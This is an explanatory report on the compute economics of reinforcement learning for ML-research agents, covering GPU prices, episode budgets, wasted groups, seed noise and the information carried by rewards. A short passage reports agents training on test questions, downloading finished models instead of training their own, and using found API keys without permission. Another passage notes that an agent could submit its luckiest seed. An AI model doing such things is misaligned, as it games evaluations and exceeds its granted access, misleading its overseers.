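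The paper gives two reasons why the model doesn't need to train on states it reached itself. At first it can't use the tools properly, so the states it reaches are poor. Once it can, the states change only slightly from one update to the next. The second reason is plausible for this run, which had only 39 updates. Over hundreds of updates, small changes can add up, and a model that has learned a new approach would still be training on GPT-4o-mini's unfinished work.

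Fixing the states also removes a step's effect on later states from the objective, even if the states would have changed little. In the full objective, a step matters partly because it leads to better or worse states later. ML-Agent rewards a successful edit only by the immediate change in the score, divided by the distance between the starting script and the best human result. If the starting script scores 0.70 and the best human 0.90, an edit that raises the score from 0.75 to 0.80 earns 0.25. An edit that makes validation more reliable but leaves the score unchanged earns nothing, even if it prevents a bad decision five steps later. An edit that temporarily worsens the score, as a change of method often does, earns a negative reward.

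Liu and colleagues estimate that reinforcement learning cost $29.14, or 0.3 cents per state, excluding the cost of collecting the stored episodes. Collection took $214.47 in API fees for GPT-4o-mini, plus GPU time for the experiments. If each of the 10,000 episodes held one GPU for the full 30 minutes, the experiments took 5,000 GPU-hours, worth about $17,000 at $3.49 per hour. The true figure is probably lower because the team chose quick tasks. A lab can reuse the states once someone has produced them.

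The team also trained the same starting model on whole episodes for 39 updates, which took far more time. On ten unseen tasks, the model trained on single steps improved the starting script by an average of 15.9%, and the one trained on whole episodes by 2.9%. This comparison shows no loss from training on single steps. But two of the ten tasks account for almost four fifths of the 15.9%, and 39 updates may be too few for whole-episode training to work, since it is harder to learn which steps earned the score when an episode has up to 15 of them.

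### Practising on the model's own states

*AceGRPO* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the single steps but takes the states from the model being trained. Each program the model writes produces a new state, and the next task is to repair the program if it crashes or improve its score if it works. The collection of states changes as the model does, so the model trains on the kinds of mistakes it currently makes.

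The software favours states from which the model's results vary. It gives each state a priority based on the last group of eight rewards:

**priority = standard deviation × (1 − mean)**

If all eight programs fail, or all eight score 0.9, the standard deviation and the priority are both zero. If four score 0 and four score 0.8, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.4, and the priority is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. The lab therefore spends less on groups without a learning signal.

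The run used 134 real Kaggle tasks and lasted 400 steps with 64 programs each, or 25,600 programs in total. Over two days, 16 H200s ran and updated the language model for a total of 768 GPU-hours, and 80 RTX 4090 gaming cards ran the experiments for a total of 3,840. Each program took an average of 1.8 minutes of H200 time and 9 minutes of gaming-card time. A table of settings in the same paper lists 520 steps, which would lower both averages by about a quarter. If each of the 25,600 scores had required a 12-hour episode on its own card, the experiments would have taken 80 times as many GPU-hours.

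Training raised the share of attempts in which the model won a medal on the 22 Kaggle tasks from 27.3% to 51.5%, averaged over three repetitions. Ordinary GRPO with the same number of steps reached 34.8%. Training without the growing collection of states reached 45.5%, and training without the priority rule reached 42.7%, each a difference of one or two tasks. On the same tasks but in a different harness, SandMLE's largest model, which is closely related to this one, also won about twice as many medals after training as before.

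The trained agent kept improving its solutions throughout a 12-hour test, while the untrained one mostly stopped improving within six hours. Single-step training evidently didn't prevent it from using a long episode well. The harness makes this easier, though, because a fixed rule determines whether the agent should repair or improve its program. Its instructions for repairs are to keep the same method, so it doesn't have to judge when to abandon a failing approach.

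Single-step training also doesn't reward the model for choices that make later steps easier. Suppose one program takes three hours and another reaches the same score in ten minutes. In a 12-hour episode, the slower program uses a quarter of the time. In single-step training, both earn the same reward, and the next step starts with a fresh time allowance. Nor does a step earn less reward for untidy code that will be hard to extend. The model may later start from a stored state containing slow or untidy code and learn to deal with it, but the reward for doing so isn't credited to the step that produced the code.

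A single-step reward has to stand in for the rest of the episode, and results depend on how it is defined. Cai and colleagues weight the program's rank among human competitors at 70% and its improvement over the previous version at 30%. After 200 steps, this reward gave a medal rate of 37.3%. Rank alone gave 19.7%, which was lower than the untrained model's rate.

A lab can also skip an experiment by looking up the stored result of an identical one or by having a trained model predict the score. These predictions are least reliable for ideas unlike those in the model's training data.

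### What cheap tasks may fail to teach

Some effects appear only at scale. With 150 examples, a small model with hand-made features often beats a large neural network, but with four million the network can win. An agent that has only worked with tiny datasets may learn to prefer the small model even where the network would do better. It also never has to handle data that doesn't fit in memory, or a training job that becomes unstable after several hours. SandMLE's results on real Kaggle tasks suggest that much of the basic skill still transfers. They are weaker evidence of transfer to research on large models, where problems of scale are a bigger part of the work.

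Short experiments give an agent no practice in planning around long waits. The *Athanor* agents ran several jobs at once, but when a program finishes in 14 seconds, an agent has no reason to start another while it waits, or to check early results and stop the job if they look bad. The overlong training job that used up more than half of Claude Opus 4.5's PostTrainBench episode would have taken 90 seconds on a SandMLE task.

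Cheap tasks may also fail to teach an agent which experiments deserve compute. SandMLE limits the number of turns, and a program that runs for 5 seconds counts the same toward that limit as one that runs for 80, so the agent has a reason to save turns but not GPU time. A lab could correct this without running anything longer by giving the agent an imaginary compute budget and charging each experiment to it. The charges would have to resemble real ones, or the agent would learn to economize on the wrong things.

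A lab could also mix a few full-length episodes into a run of short ones, but even a few take a lot of compute. In a run of SandMLE's size, one group of four full-length episodes every eight steps would total about 50 episodes. At the middle estimate of ten GPU-hours each, they would need about 500 GPU-hours, as much as the experiments in all 6,400 short episodes. If every step waited for its slowest episode, they would also add more than four days to a run whose experiments otherwise take eight hours.

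## Turning a compute budget into a number of episodes

Whether a lab needs to shorten its episodes depends on how many full-length ones it can afford. The basic calculation is a division:

**episodes = budget ÷ (price per GPU-hour × GPU-hours per episode)**

At $3 per GPU-hour, an episode of ten GPU-hours costs $30, so $10 million buys about 330,000 of them.

### The price of a GPU-hour

The hourly price of an H100 chip varies by more than a factor of four between providers. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October an index of completed rentals stood at $2.74 per hour, while the median advertised rate was $3.53. The index gives larger rentals more weight, so it is probably closer to what a lab would pay for a training run. The big cloud companies charge more. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025, updated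 October 2026) lists Amazon's prepaid blocks at $5.97 and prices across providers from $1.49 to $6.98.

Customers who commit for longer usually pay less per hour. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, a one-year H100 contract cost $1.70 per hour in October 2025 and $2.35 in March 2026. In early 2026, providers had no GPUs left to rent on demand.

| Way of renting an H100 | Price per hour | Ten-GPU-hour episodes for $10 million |
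|---|---|---|
| Cheapest listing, IntuitionLabs | $1.49 | 671,000 |
| One-year contract in March, SemiAnalysis | $2.35 | 426,000 |
| Completed rentals in October, EconoTimes | $2.74 | 365,000 |
| Median advertised rate in October, EconoTimes | $3.53 | 283,000 |
| Amazon's prepaid blocks, IntuitionLabs | $5.97 | 168,000 |
| Most expensive listing, IntuitionLabs | $6.98 | 143,000 |

The calculations below use $3, which is between the two October figures. At $3.49, the rate used for most of the earlier dollar amounts, every episode count would be 14% lower.

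A lab that needs GPUs for only a few months can run more episodes in that time on a short contract than on a year-long one, even at a higher hourly price. At $2.35 per GPU-hour, $10 million rents about 486 H100s for a year. If each episode uses one GPU for ten hours, they can run 426,000 episodes in a year, but only 105,000 in the first 90 days. At $3, the same money rents about 1,540 H100s for 90 days, enough for 333,000 episodes.

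Newer chips cost far more to rent. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) puts the B200 at $9.52 per hour in late November. An H100 costs $2.74 per hour, so a B200 would have to run an experiment about 3.5 times as fast to justify its price. A small Kaggle program that can't keep even an H100 busy won't speed up nearly that much, so a lab should run such experiments on older chips.

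Leading labs can get the new chips for less because they sign contracts that last for years. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that a megawatt of AI computing cost $9.7 million to $18.7 million a year on five-year contracts and about $40 million a year on commitments of three to six months. If a B200 with its share of servers and cooling draws 2 kilowatts, a megawatt supports 500 of them, and the long contracts cost $2.20 to $4.30 per GPU-hour and the short ones about $9.10. On these figures, a leading lab gets two to four times as many episodes per dollar as a start-up that rents similar hardware for a few months.

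Any price also goes out of date. An H100 index in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* fell from $6.62 in the second half of 2023 to $2.80 in March 2026. The direction of GPU prices in late 2026 was unclear. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reports that GPU rents rose during the year while token prices plunged. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus of supply, but EconoTimes reported a weekly rise for the H100 in late November. Cheaper tokens also weaken the argument for pricing training at API rates, because a lab gives up less customer revenue when it uses its GPUs for training.

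### What a leading lab spends

In October 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the financial filing required before a company sells shares to the public. It reported compute and infrastructure expenses of $8.945 billion for the first half of the year, nearly four times the $2.334 billion of a year earlier (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026). At $3 per GPU-hour, that would have rented almost 700,000 H100s around the clock for those six months. The total presumably includes the cost of serving customers, which EconoTimes doesn't separate from the cost of training.

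Press reports also give much larger sums for Anthropic's future compute spending. Forlini (2026) reports that the company plans to spend up to $567 billion, and Mowshowitz (2026) puts its commitments at roughly $800 billion. Even the smaller sum is more than 30 times what Anthropic spends in a year at its first-half rate, so neither figure is an annual budget.

In *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, judges that reinforcement learning was a small fraction of total training cost at the time of OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3. The share has probably grown since, because labs have extended reinforcement learning to many tasks beyond mathematics and coding.

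A rough estimate for ML research requires three guesses about how Anthropic divides its spending, which is $17.9 billion per year at its first-half rate. If half of that goes to research and training, reinforcement learning gets 10% of that half, and ML research tasks get a tenth of the reinforcement learning budget, that leaves $89 million, or about 3 million episodes at $30 each. If reinforcement learning gets 50% instead, ML research gets $447 million, or about 15 million episodes. Only the $17.9 billion is based on disclosed spending. Mowshowitz interprets the filing to mean that the company's core business plan is to build AI that improves AI, so a tenth for ML research may be too low.

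### Episodes by budget

| GPU-hours per episode | $100,000 | $10 million | $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02, about one mathematics episode | 1.7 million | 167 million | 17 billion |
| 1 | 33,000 | 3.3 million | 333 million |
| 10 | 3,300 | 330,000 | 33 million |
| 100 | 330 | 33,000 | 3.3 million |
| 1,000 | 33 | 3,300 | 330,000 |

R1-Zero used 5.3 million mathematics episodes. A lab would need about $160 million to run the same number of ten-GPU-hour episodes. With $100,000, it could run 33 episodes of 1,000 GPU-hours each, enough for four tasks with a group of eight episodes per task.

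### Counting from a cluster and a deadline

A lab that already has its GPUs can start from the hardware instead:

**episodes = (GPUs ÷ GPUs per episode) × (days available ÷ episode length in days)**

The three organisations below are hypothetical. Each has a cluster for 90 days, and renting the clusters for that long at $3 per GPU-hour would cost about $100,000, $10 million and $1 billion. The ten-GPU-hour episodes use one GPU for ten hours, and the 100-GPU-hour episodes use eight GPUs for 12.5 hours.

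| | GPUs | Episodes of 10 GPU-hours | Episodes of 100 GPU-hours | What runs out first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic group | 16 | 3,500 | 345 | GPU-hours |
| Start-up | 1,536 | 332,000 | 33,000 | Money |
| Leading lab | 153,600 | 33 million | 3.3 million | Tasks and time for updates |

The totals match those in the previous table because the clusters are busy throughout, but the second method also shows whether an episode fits on the cluster. The academic group can run only two eight-GPU episodes at once. It has enough GPU-hours for 34 episodes of 1,000 GPU-hours each, but it couldn't run even one that needs 64 GPUs at the same time.

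With ten-hour episodes and batches of 128, the academic group gets 27 updates. Its best option is to shorten the episodes. At one GPU-hour each, it would get 270 updates.

The start-up can run enough episodes for a long training run, so its main limit is money. It also has to find 1,500 GPUs that are free at the same time, which would have been difficult in early 2026.

For the leading lab, time is the tighter limit. It can make about 1,700 updates in ninety days if episodes last ten hours and training tolerates a staleness of 8. To use all 33 million episodes, it would need batches of about 19,000, compared with 512 for R1-Zero. If each episode used 100 GPU-hours instead, the lab could still run about 2,400 per update. A lab of this size therefore has more reason to improve the training value of its episodes than to reduce the compute they use.

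### What the simple division leaves out

Both methods assume that every GPU-hour goes into a useful training episode. The next table starts with $10 million and ten-GPU-hour episodes and subtracts the other costs. The percentages are assumptions, and each applies to what remains after the previous row.

| Deduction | Share removed | Episodes left |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 333,000 |
| Other work on the same GPUs | 20% | 267,000 |
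| Trial runs and repeats | 50% | 133,000 |
| Weight updates and progress tests | 10% | 120,000 |
| Episodes lost or discarded | 15% | 102,000 |
| Groups in which all scores are equal | 25% | 77,000 |

Less than a quarter of the original number remains. At the same percentages, the academic group would have about 800 useful episodes left, or six batches of 128.

Trial runs are the largest deduction from the compute budget, and papers rarely include them in the reported cost. The $11,800 for *Athanor* paid for one campaign. Zhou and colleagues had run earlier campaigns, and after each they read the agents' records to find slow steps and confusing commands, then improved the tools. A lab setting up its first training run on ML research should expect similar work, some of which will need full-length episodes because some faults appear only after hours.

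Agents need to be tested repeatedly because their results vary so much. Rank and colleagues could afford three runs for only the leading agents and ran the others once. The models that GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained averaged 30.8 on a test of calling software functions correctly, with a standard deviation of 50.8 between runs. Measuring progress during training also requires repeated tests. Testing one version of a model three times on all 28 PostTrainBench pairings can take 840 GPU-hours, as much as 84 training episodes.

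Weight updates use little compute compared with the episodes. If an update takes 10 GPU-hours, as assumed in the worked example, it uses less than 1% as much compute as 128 episodes of 10 GPU-hours each, not counting idle time between updates.

The deduction for lost episodes could be much smaller or larger than 15%. The *Athanor* campaign lost less than 1% of its GPU-hours to machine failures, whereas Chen and colleagues discarded 60% of the episodes in one run. The 25% deduction for equal scores is probably too high for Kaggle-style tasks, except early in training, when all the attempts may fail.

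The table has no row for the agent's inference because the ten GPU-hours already cover both inference and grading. But paying for an outside judge can greatly reduce the number of episodes. At the $66 per submission that Starace and colleagues paid, a $30 episode would cost $96, and $10 million would buy 104,000 episodes instead of 333,000.

Company policy determines when the GPUs go to other uses. If customers are waiting for capacity, the training team may get fewer GPUs than planned, or get them only at night.

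### When the tasks run out first

DeepSWE averaged 23 episodes per task, and other published runs on mathematics and coding were close to that. At the same rate, the budgets above would need this many different tasks:

| GPU-hours per episode | $100,000 | $10 million | $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,400 | 145,000 | 14 million |
| 10 | 145 | 14,500 | 1.4 million |
| 100 | 14 | 1,450 | 145,000 |
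| 1,000 | 1 | 145 | 14,500 |

The six benchmarks compared earlier contain 139 tasks in total. That is roughly enough for a $100,000 run with ten-GPU-hour episodes, but a hundredth of what a $10 million run would need.

A lab can reuse tasks. With 139 tasks, the $10 million run would have about 2,400 episodes per task, twice as many as the Arctic-SWE run that kept reusing 160 tasks. Repetition eventually stops helping, because a model that has mastered a task, or settled on one approach to it, produces groups of episodes with similar scores.

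Agents can settle on an approach quickly. Within an hour, all four agents in the *Athanor* campaign were building on the same public collection of worked reasoning examples. Zhou and colleagues consider the small number of different ideas the clearest limit they observed. The alternatives the agents tried later scored lower, so the first choice may have been a good one. Even if it was, the 2,000th episode on the task would probably repeat much of what the model had already tried.

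Combining existing parts produces more tasks, but they vary less than their number suggests. Adding a fifth model to PostTrainBench would create seven more tasks, but an agent that had learned to prepare training data for one small model would already know most of what the new tasks require. There are more possible replication tasks, since every new paper with a testable result could become one. The lab still has to write a list of requirements for each paper and check that the available GPUs are enough to replicate it.

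Building a sound task also means preventing cheating. Rank and colleagues caught agents training on the test questions, downloading finished models instead of training their own, and generating data without permission using API keys they had found. *Athanor* blocked outside models, removed test questions from the training data and kept a second set of tests that the agents didn't know existed. A lab can reuse such safeguards for similar tasks, but a new kind of task usually has new loopholes.

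Good tasks could cost more than the compute. With ten-GPU-hour episodes, 23 attempts at a task cost $690 in compute. If each task costs $2,400 to make, in line with Mechanize's argument for spending a few thousand dollars, 14,500 tasks cost $35 million, three and a half times the compute budget. With 100-GPU-hour episodes, the attempts cost $6,900 per task, more than making the task. A lab is therefore most likely to run out of tasks before compute when episodes are short or the budget is very large.

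The obvious remedy is to generate tasks automatically. SandMLE produced 848 usable tasks from 60 originals, and the same method could produce thousands more. But they would all use tiny datasets and take their basic structure from the same 60 competitions. Variety seems to matter, since Epoch AI thinks reinforcement learning has probably become considerably more efficient since o1 and o3, largely because of better and more diverse tasks.

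### Which input matters most

| Input | Plausible range | Effect on the number of episodes |
|---|---|---|
| GPU-hours per episode | 1–100 | Factor of 100 |
| Share of a leading lab's compute spending that goes to ML research episodes | 0.5%–10% | Factor of 20 |
| Share of GPU-hours left after the deductions | 20%–60% | Factor of 3 |
| Price per GPU-hour | $2–$6 | Factor of 3 |

For an outsider estimating how many episodes a leading lab can run, the first two uncertainties combine to a factor of 2,000. A lab knows its own budget, so in its planning the GPU-hours per episode matter far more than anything else.

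Cheaper inference would increase the number of episodes only slightly. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls five- to tenfold per year. In the middle estimate, an episode uses one GPU-hour for inference and grading and nine for experiments. If the one GPU-hour fell at that rate and the nine stayed the same, the budget would buy about 10% more episodes after a year.

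A lab can measure the most important input, the average cost of an episode, before committing the budget. A pilot of 100 episodes that average $30 each costs $3,000. If the standard deviation of the episodes' cost is as large as the average, the pilot estimates the average to within about 20%. The lab would have to repeat the measurement during training, because the average can change.

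## How much a model can learn from one episode

With $10 million, a lab can pay for about 333,000 episodes of ten GPU-hours each. Whether that is enough depends on how much the model learns from each episode. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), Toby Ord argues that it learns very little. He measures information in bits, where one bit is the information gained from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

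### At most one bit

Language models start with pre-training, in which they predict existing text one token at a time and learn from every mistake. A token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 could convey up to about 16 bits, but Ord estimates about 3 bits per token for most of pre-training, because text is fairly predictable. As a check, he divides the roughly 3 × 10¹³ bits that GPT-4's weights can hold by its roughly 10¹³ training tokens, which also gives 3.

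A pass-or-fail score conveys at most one bit, however long the episode is. A model that writes 10,000 tokens before it is scored therefore receives at most 0.0001 bits per token, and one that writes a million receives at most 0.000001. Ord concludes that an hour of reinforcement learning offers 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information than an hour of pre-training.

The score conveys a full bit only if the model succeeds half the time. *bits per sample*, a post on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, gives the general formula for a success rate *p*:

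$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p) \log_2 (1-p)$$

An episode scored only as a success or a failure gives an average of 1 bit of information at a success rate of 50%, 0.47 bits at 10% and 0.08 bits at 1%. At 1%, a success gives 6.6 bits, but 99 of every 100 episodes fail, and each failure gives only about 0.01 bits. A model that sees the correct answer gets the 6.6 bits every time, so imitation is a better way to start on tasks that the model almost never solves.

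Ord counts tokens but not the GPU time that experiments take. At the reading speed LMSYS measured, one GPU processes about 23.5 million tokens per hour. Training on a token takes about three times the computation of reading it, so one GPU could pre-train a model on roughly 8 million tokens per hour, or 24 million bits at 3 bits per token.

| Training | GPU-hours per episode | Maximum bits per GPU-hour |
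|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | No episodes | About 24 million |
| Mathematics, R1-Zero | 0.019 | 53 |
| Coding, DeepSWE | 0.09 | 11 |
| ML research, middle estimate | 10 | 0.1 |
| ML research, high estimate | 100 | 0.01 |

For an ML research episode that uses a million tokens and ten GPU-hours, Ord's method implies that a model learns 3 million times less information per unit of compute from reinforcement learning than from pre-training. Including the GPU-hours raises that factor to 240 million. The whole $10 million run would provide at most 333,000 bits of information, or 42 kilobytes.

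### Episodes wasted on tasks that are too hard or too easy

GRPO learns nothing from a group whose episodes all pass or all fail. With a success rate *p* and groups of *G* episodes, the chance of mixed results is

$$P(\text{mixed}) = 1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

On average, a lab has to run 1 ÷ P(mixed) groups to get one mixed group. The table assumes groups of eight episodes at $30 each.

| Success rate | Bits per episode | Groups with mixed results | Episodes per mixed group | Cost per mixed group |
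|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 99% | 8 | $240 |
| 20% or 80% | 0.72 | 83% | 10 | $290 |
| 10% or 90% | 0.47 | 57% | 14 | $420 |
| 5% or 95% | 0.29 | 34% | 24 | $710 |
| 1% or 99% | 0.08 | 8% | 104 | $3,100 |

Tasks don't need a success rate of exactly 50%. Groups of eight are mixed at least half the time if the success rate is between about 8% and 92% (*Follow the Mixed Groups*, 2026). Larger groups are of limited help outside that range. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) proves that when successes are rare, a mixed group takes at least 1 ÷ *p* episodes on average, where *p* is the success rate, whatever the group size. At a 1% success rate, that minimum is 100 episodes, and groups of eight already come close to it.

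The waste for a whole run depends on its mixture of tasks. Suppose the $10 million run spends 40% of its episodes on tasks the model solves 1% of the time, 40% on tasks it solves 30% of the time, and 20% on tasks it solves 99% of the time:

| Tasks | Episodes | Share in groups without mixed results | Wasted episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too hard, 1% | 133,000 | 92% | 123,000 |
| Suitable, 30% | 133,000 | 6% | 8,000 |
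| Too easy, 99% | 67,000 | 92% | 62,000 |
| Total | 333,000 | 58% | 192,000 |

The run wastes $5.8 million, even though its average success rate of 32% looks healthy. If every task had that rate, less than 5% of the episodes would be wasted. A lab therefore needs to know the success rate of each task, because the average doesn't show how much of the run is wasted.

Real runs waste about as much as this example. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports training two coding agents on batches of 64 groups. On average, only 26 groups had mixed results in one run and 31 in the other. If each episode took ten GPU-hours, the 38 groups without mixed results in the worse run would cost $9,100 per step. The previous section's 25% deduction for groups with equal scores is therefore too low for pass-or-fail tasks. At the rates in these two runs, $10 million would buy about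 41,000 to 49,000 useful episodes instead of 77,000.

Zhu and colleagues reduced the waste by changing where episodes start. If only one or two episodes in a group succeed, their software replays the beginning of a successful one and lets the model continue from there. If six or seven succeed, it replays the beginning of a failed one. The smaller model matched ordinary training's best score in 66 hours instead of 133. But the software replays an episode by running its commands again, which is quick for a bug fix, while an ML research agent would have to repeat its training jobs unless the lab had saved the files they produced.

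Another approach is to predict which tasks will become useful. Ellison, Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Where Groups Split*, briefly trained a model on 512 mathematics problems, then attempted every problem in the collection four times with the original model and four times with the new one. They favoured problems that had become solvable but not easy. The share of mixed groups in the main run rose from 46% to 61%, and accuracy from 37.7% to 39.5%. The preparation used 14.7% as many episodes as the main run, a modest addition because the main run attempted each problem 64 times. In a run with 23 episodes per task, the eight test attempts alone would increase the number of episodes by 35%.

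These calculations assume that the episodes in a group are independent and equally likely to succeed. Real agent tasks don't fit this assumption exactly, according to *PATS* (2026), so a lab should also count the mixed groups in a pilot run.

### The same code, different scores

Numerical scores rarely tie, but some differences are due to chance. Training a model involves random choices, such as its initial weights and the order of the data, and a number called the seed determines them. With a different seed, the same code produces a slightly different model and a different score.

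This seed noise is often as large as the improvements researchers are looking for. *SERA* (2026) reports 78 experiments on coding agents, each with three seeds, in which scores had a median standard deviation of 1.2 percentage points. In several cases, changing the seed reversed the conclusion about which method was best. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that results varied about twice as much between seeds as the usual error bar suggests, because it covers only the choice of test questions.

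The NanoGPT speedrun shows how many repeats a small improvement requires. *modded nanoGPT WR* (2026) describes a version of the training code with a small change to the model and 30 fewer training steps. Ten runs of the old code had an average loss of 3.27941, with a standard deviation of 0.00145. Ten runs of the new code averaged 3.27865, with a standard deviation of 0.00105. The difference is 0.00076, and its standard error is

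$$\sqrt{\frac{0.00145^2 + 0.00105^2}{10}} = 0.00057$$

A difference of 1.3 standard errors would arise by chance about one time in five. The post gives a probability of 0.0014 for this comparison, but that number fits a test of whether the new code's average is below the contest's threshold of 3.28. The change to the model does work, since the loss rose to 3.28316 when the team cut the 30 steps without changing the model, far more than noise could explain.

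To detect a real improvement δ four times out of five, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, each version needs about

$$n = 16 \left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

runs, where σ is the standard deviation between seeds. In this example, σ is about 0.00127 and δ is 0.00076, so *n* is about 44. Each run takes 80 seconds on eight GPUs, or 0.18 GPU-hours. The comparison therefore costs about 16 GPU-hours, compared with 0.36 for a single run of each version.

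| Real improvement | Runs of each version | Total GPU-hours if each run takes one |
|---|---|---|
| Twice the seed noise | 4 | 8 |
| Equal to the seed noise | 16 | 32 |
| Half the seed noise | 64 | 128 |
| A quarter of the seed noise | 256 | 512 |

An agent can avoid most of these repeats by testing in stages. The speedrun team ran each idea once, eliminated about a third, and repeated only the rest. The agent in *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) first measures how much results vary between seeds on each problem, then tries an idea with one seed and adds another seed only if the result is unclear. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two agents used about 14,000 GPU-hours for about 10,000 runs, and repeated one leading result 8 times and another 31 times. At the average of 1.4 GPU-hours per run, 31 repeats take 43 GPU-hours, more than four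 episodes use at the middle estimate.

Reinforcement learning needs fewer repeats than a research claim does, because it averages over many episodes and can tolerate some wrong scores. The lab has to choose between scoring each program more often and running more episodes. For a fixed budget, the noise in the weight updates is smallest when the number of scoring runs per episode is about

$$m = \frac{\text{seed noise}}{\text{real spread between episodes}} \times \sqrt{\frac{\text{cost of the episode before scoring}}{\text{cost of one scoring run}}}$$

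Suppose an episode takes ten GPU-hours before scoring, and each scoring run takes one. If the seed noise equals the real spread, *m* is about 3, and the episode takes 13 GPU-hours in total instead of the 11 it would take with one scoring run. If the noise is a third of the spread, one scoring run is enough.

The formula assumes that the agent can't select lucky results. An agent that tries ten seeds and submits the best result gains about 1.5 standard deviations without improving anything, and training would reward it for doing so. The grader should therefore rerun the code with new seeds.

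Better evaluation can also reduce noise without extra training runs. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) studied agents that spent three days searching for better solutions to Kaggle tasks. When the agents measured their progress on data they had split themselves, a lucky split could make a worse solution win. Their average percentile among human competitors was 56.8 after one day and 56.3 after three. When the software scored every solution on the same hidden data, the average rose from 71.8 to 76.0 over the same period. The new procedure also stopped bugs from making agents report wrong scores, so less noise probably explains only part of the gain.

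An agent's results also vary from one attempt to the next. In *ML-AutoResearch* (2026), a trained 8-billion-parameter agent produced a valid solution to an image classification task in two of three attempts. Training depends on this variation because the agent learns from differences between attempts in the same group.

### How many bits a numerical score adds

Ord acknowledges that a numerical score can convey more than one bit, but doubts that a model can extract more than a few useful bits from it. *sft v rl* (2025) collects replies from researchers, including Susan Zhang, who argues that the one-bit limit comes from giving only a pass-or-fail score at the end and isn't a property of reinforcement learning in general.

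For ML engineering, seed noise determines how much a numerical score adds. If the real differences between episodes and the noise both follow bell curves, a standard result from information theory gives

$$\text{bits} = \tfrac{1}{2} \log_2\left(1 + \left(\frac{\text{real spread}}{\text{seed noise}}\right)^2\right)$$

The score conveys half a bit when the spread among the programs equals the noise, 1.7 bits when the spread is three times the noise, and 3.3 bits when it is ten times the noise. Ord's guess of a few bits is therefore about right. Early in training, when some programs are poor and others good, a numerical score clearly conveys more information than a pass or fail. Later, when all the programs are good and differ by less than the noise, the score can convey less than one bit.

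The scale of the reward can also hide these extra bits. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to propose changes to NanoGPT. The reward was 1 divided by the loss, or 0 if the program failed. The original code, with a loss of 3.255, gets 0.3072, and a good early idea, with a loss of 3.237, gets 0.3089. A crash therefore lowers the reward by 180 times as much as the good idea raises it. In a group with some crashes, the reward works almost like a pass/fail score for whether the program ran. The model's average reward rose, but its best results didn't improve, and it settled on a few ideas that were easy to implement. A lab could avoid this by ranking the valid programs and setting the penalty for a crash separately.

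Tian and Yang used a more informative reward for their speedrun experiment. It combined a reward for speed with a bonus that grew steadily as the loss fell, so the model could still learn from a group in which every attempt missed the target. Single-step training provides more bits of information by scoring each experiment separately.

### Whether a bit about success is worth more

Most of the information in pre-training concerns wording that has little to do with whether the model can complete a task. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning works because the few bits it provides all concern success. The post notes that models can improve noticeably within ten training steps. It also reports that fine-tuning a model on its own successful answers works less well than reinforcement learning, even though fine-tuning uses information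 from every token.

An experiment with very small weight updates supports this reply. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on school mathematics but let only 13 numbers change, or 26 bytes in all. Reinforcement learning raised the model's accuracy from 76% to 91%, while imitating written solutions raised it to only 83%. Another table in the paper gives the untrained model's accuracy as 88%, based on other researchers' results, so some of the gain may come from learning the expected answer format. Reinforcement learning's advantage over imitation holds with either starting figure.

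Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* reports a similar result on a larger scale. The company trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 answers each. This provides at most one bit per answer, or about 320,000 bits in total. Training about 3 million added parameters worked as well as training all 8 billion. The $10 million ML research run would provide about the same number of bits if its scores were pass or fail.

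These models already had most of the mathematical knowledge they needed, and a model trained to do ML research must likewise start with most of the knowledge that work requires. Reinforcement learning can teach an agent to check its data or start with a quick experiment if it sometimes does so already, but 333,000 scores can't supply a large body of missing knowledge. AceGRPO's model could already write Kaggle solutions, and it nearly doubled its medal rate after 25,600 scored programs.

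The argument also requires that the score measure success. A Kaggle score on held-out data comes close, apart from seed noise. A replication score also reflects the judge's mistakes.

### What an upper bound can't tell

Ord notes that a model may learn less than the maximum, in both pre-training and reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) explains that efficiency depends on what information an agent seeks, how it seeks it and what it retains. The ratio of 240 million therefore compares two upper bounds, and the ratio between the amounts actually learned may be different.

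How much a model learns from a score depends partly on the training method. In *sft v rl*, Rishabh Agarwal argues that a very rare success should change the weights more than a common one. GRPO does this to some extent. A single success in a group of eight has an advantage of +2.65, compared with +1 for each success when half the group succeeds. But +2.65 is the maximum for a group of eight, even if the model would succeed only once in a million attempts.

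The one-bit limit applies to the score. The logs of an ML research episode contain far more information, including error messages, loss curves and the results of every experiment. The agent uses this information during the episode, but GRPO trains the model on it only through the final score. *bits per sample* makes the same point about an entrepreneur, who learns much more from running a company than whether it succeeded. A lab could use more of the information in the logs by also training the model to predict each experiment's result from its code. This would be especially valuable in ML research, where the experiments have already used several GPU-hours.

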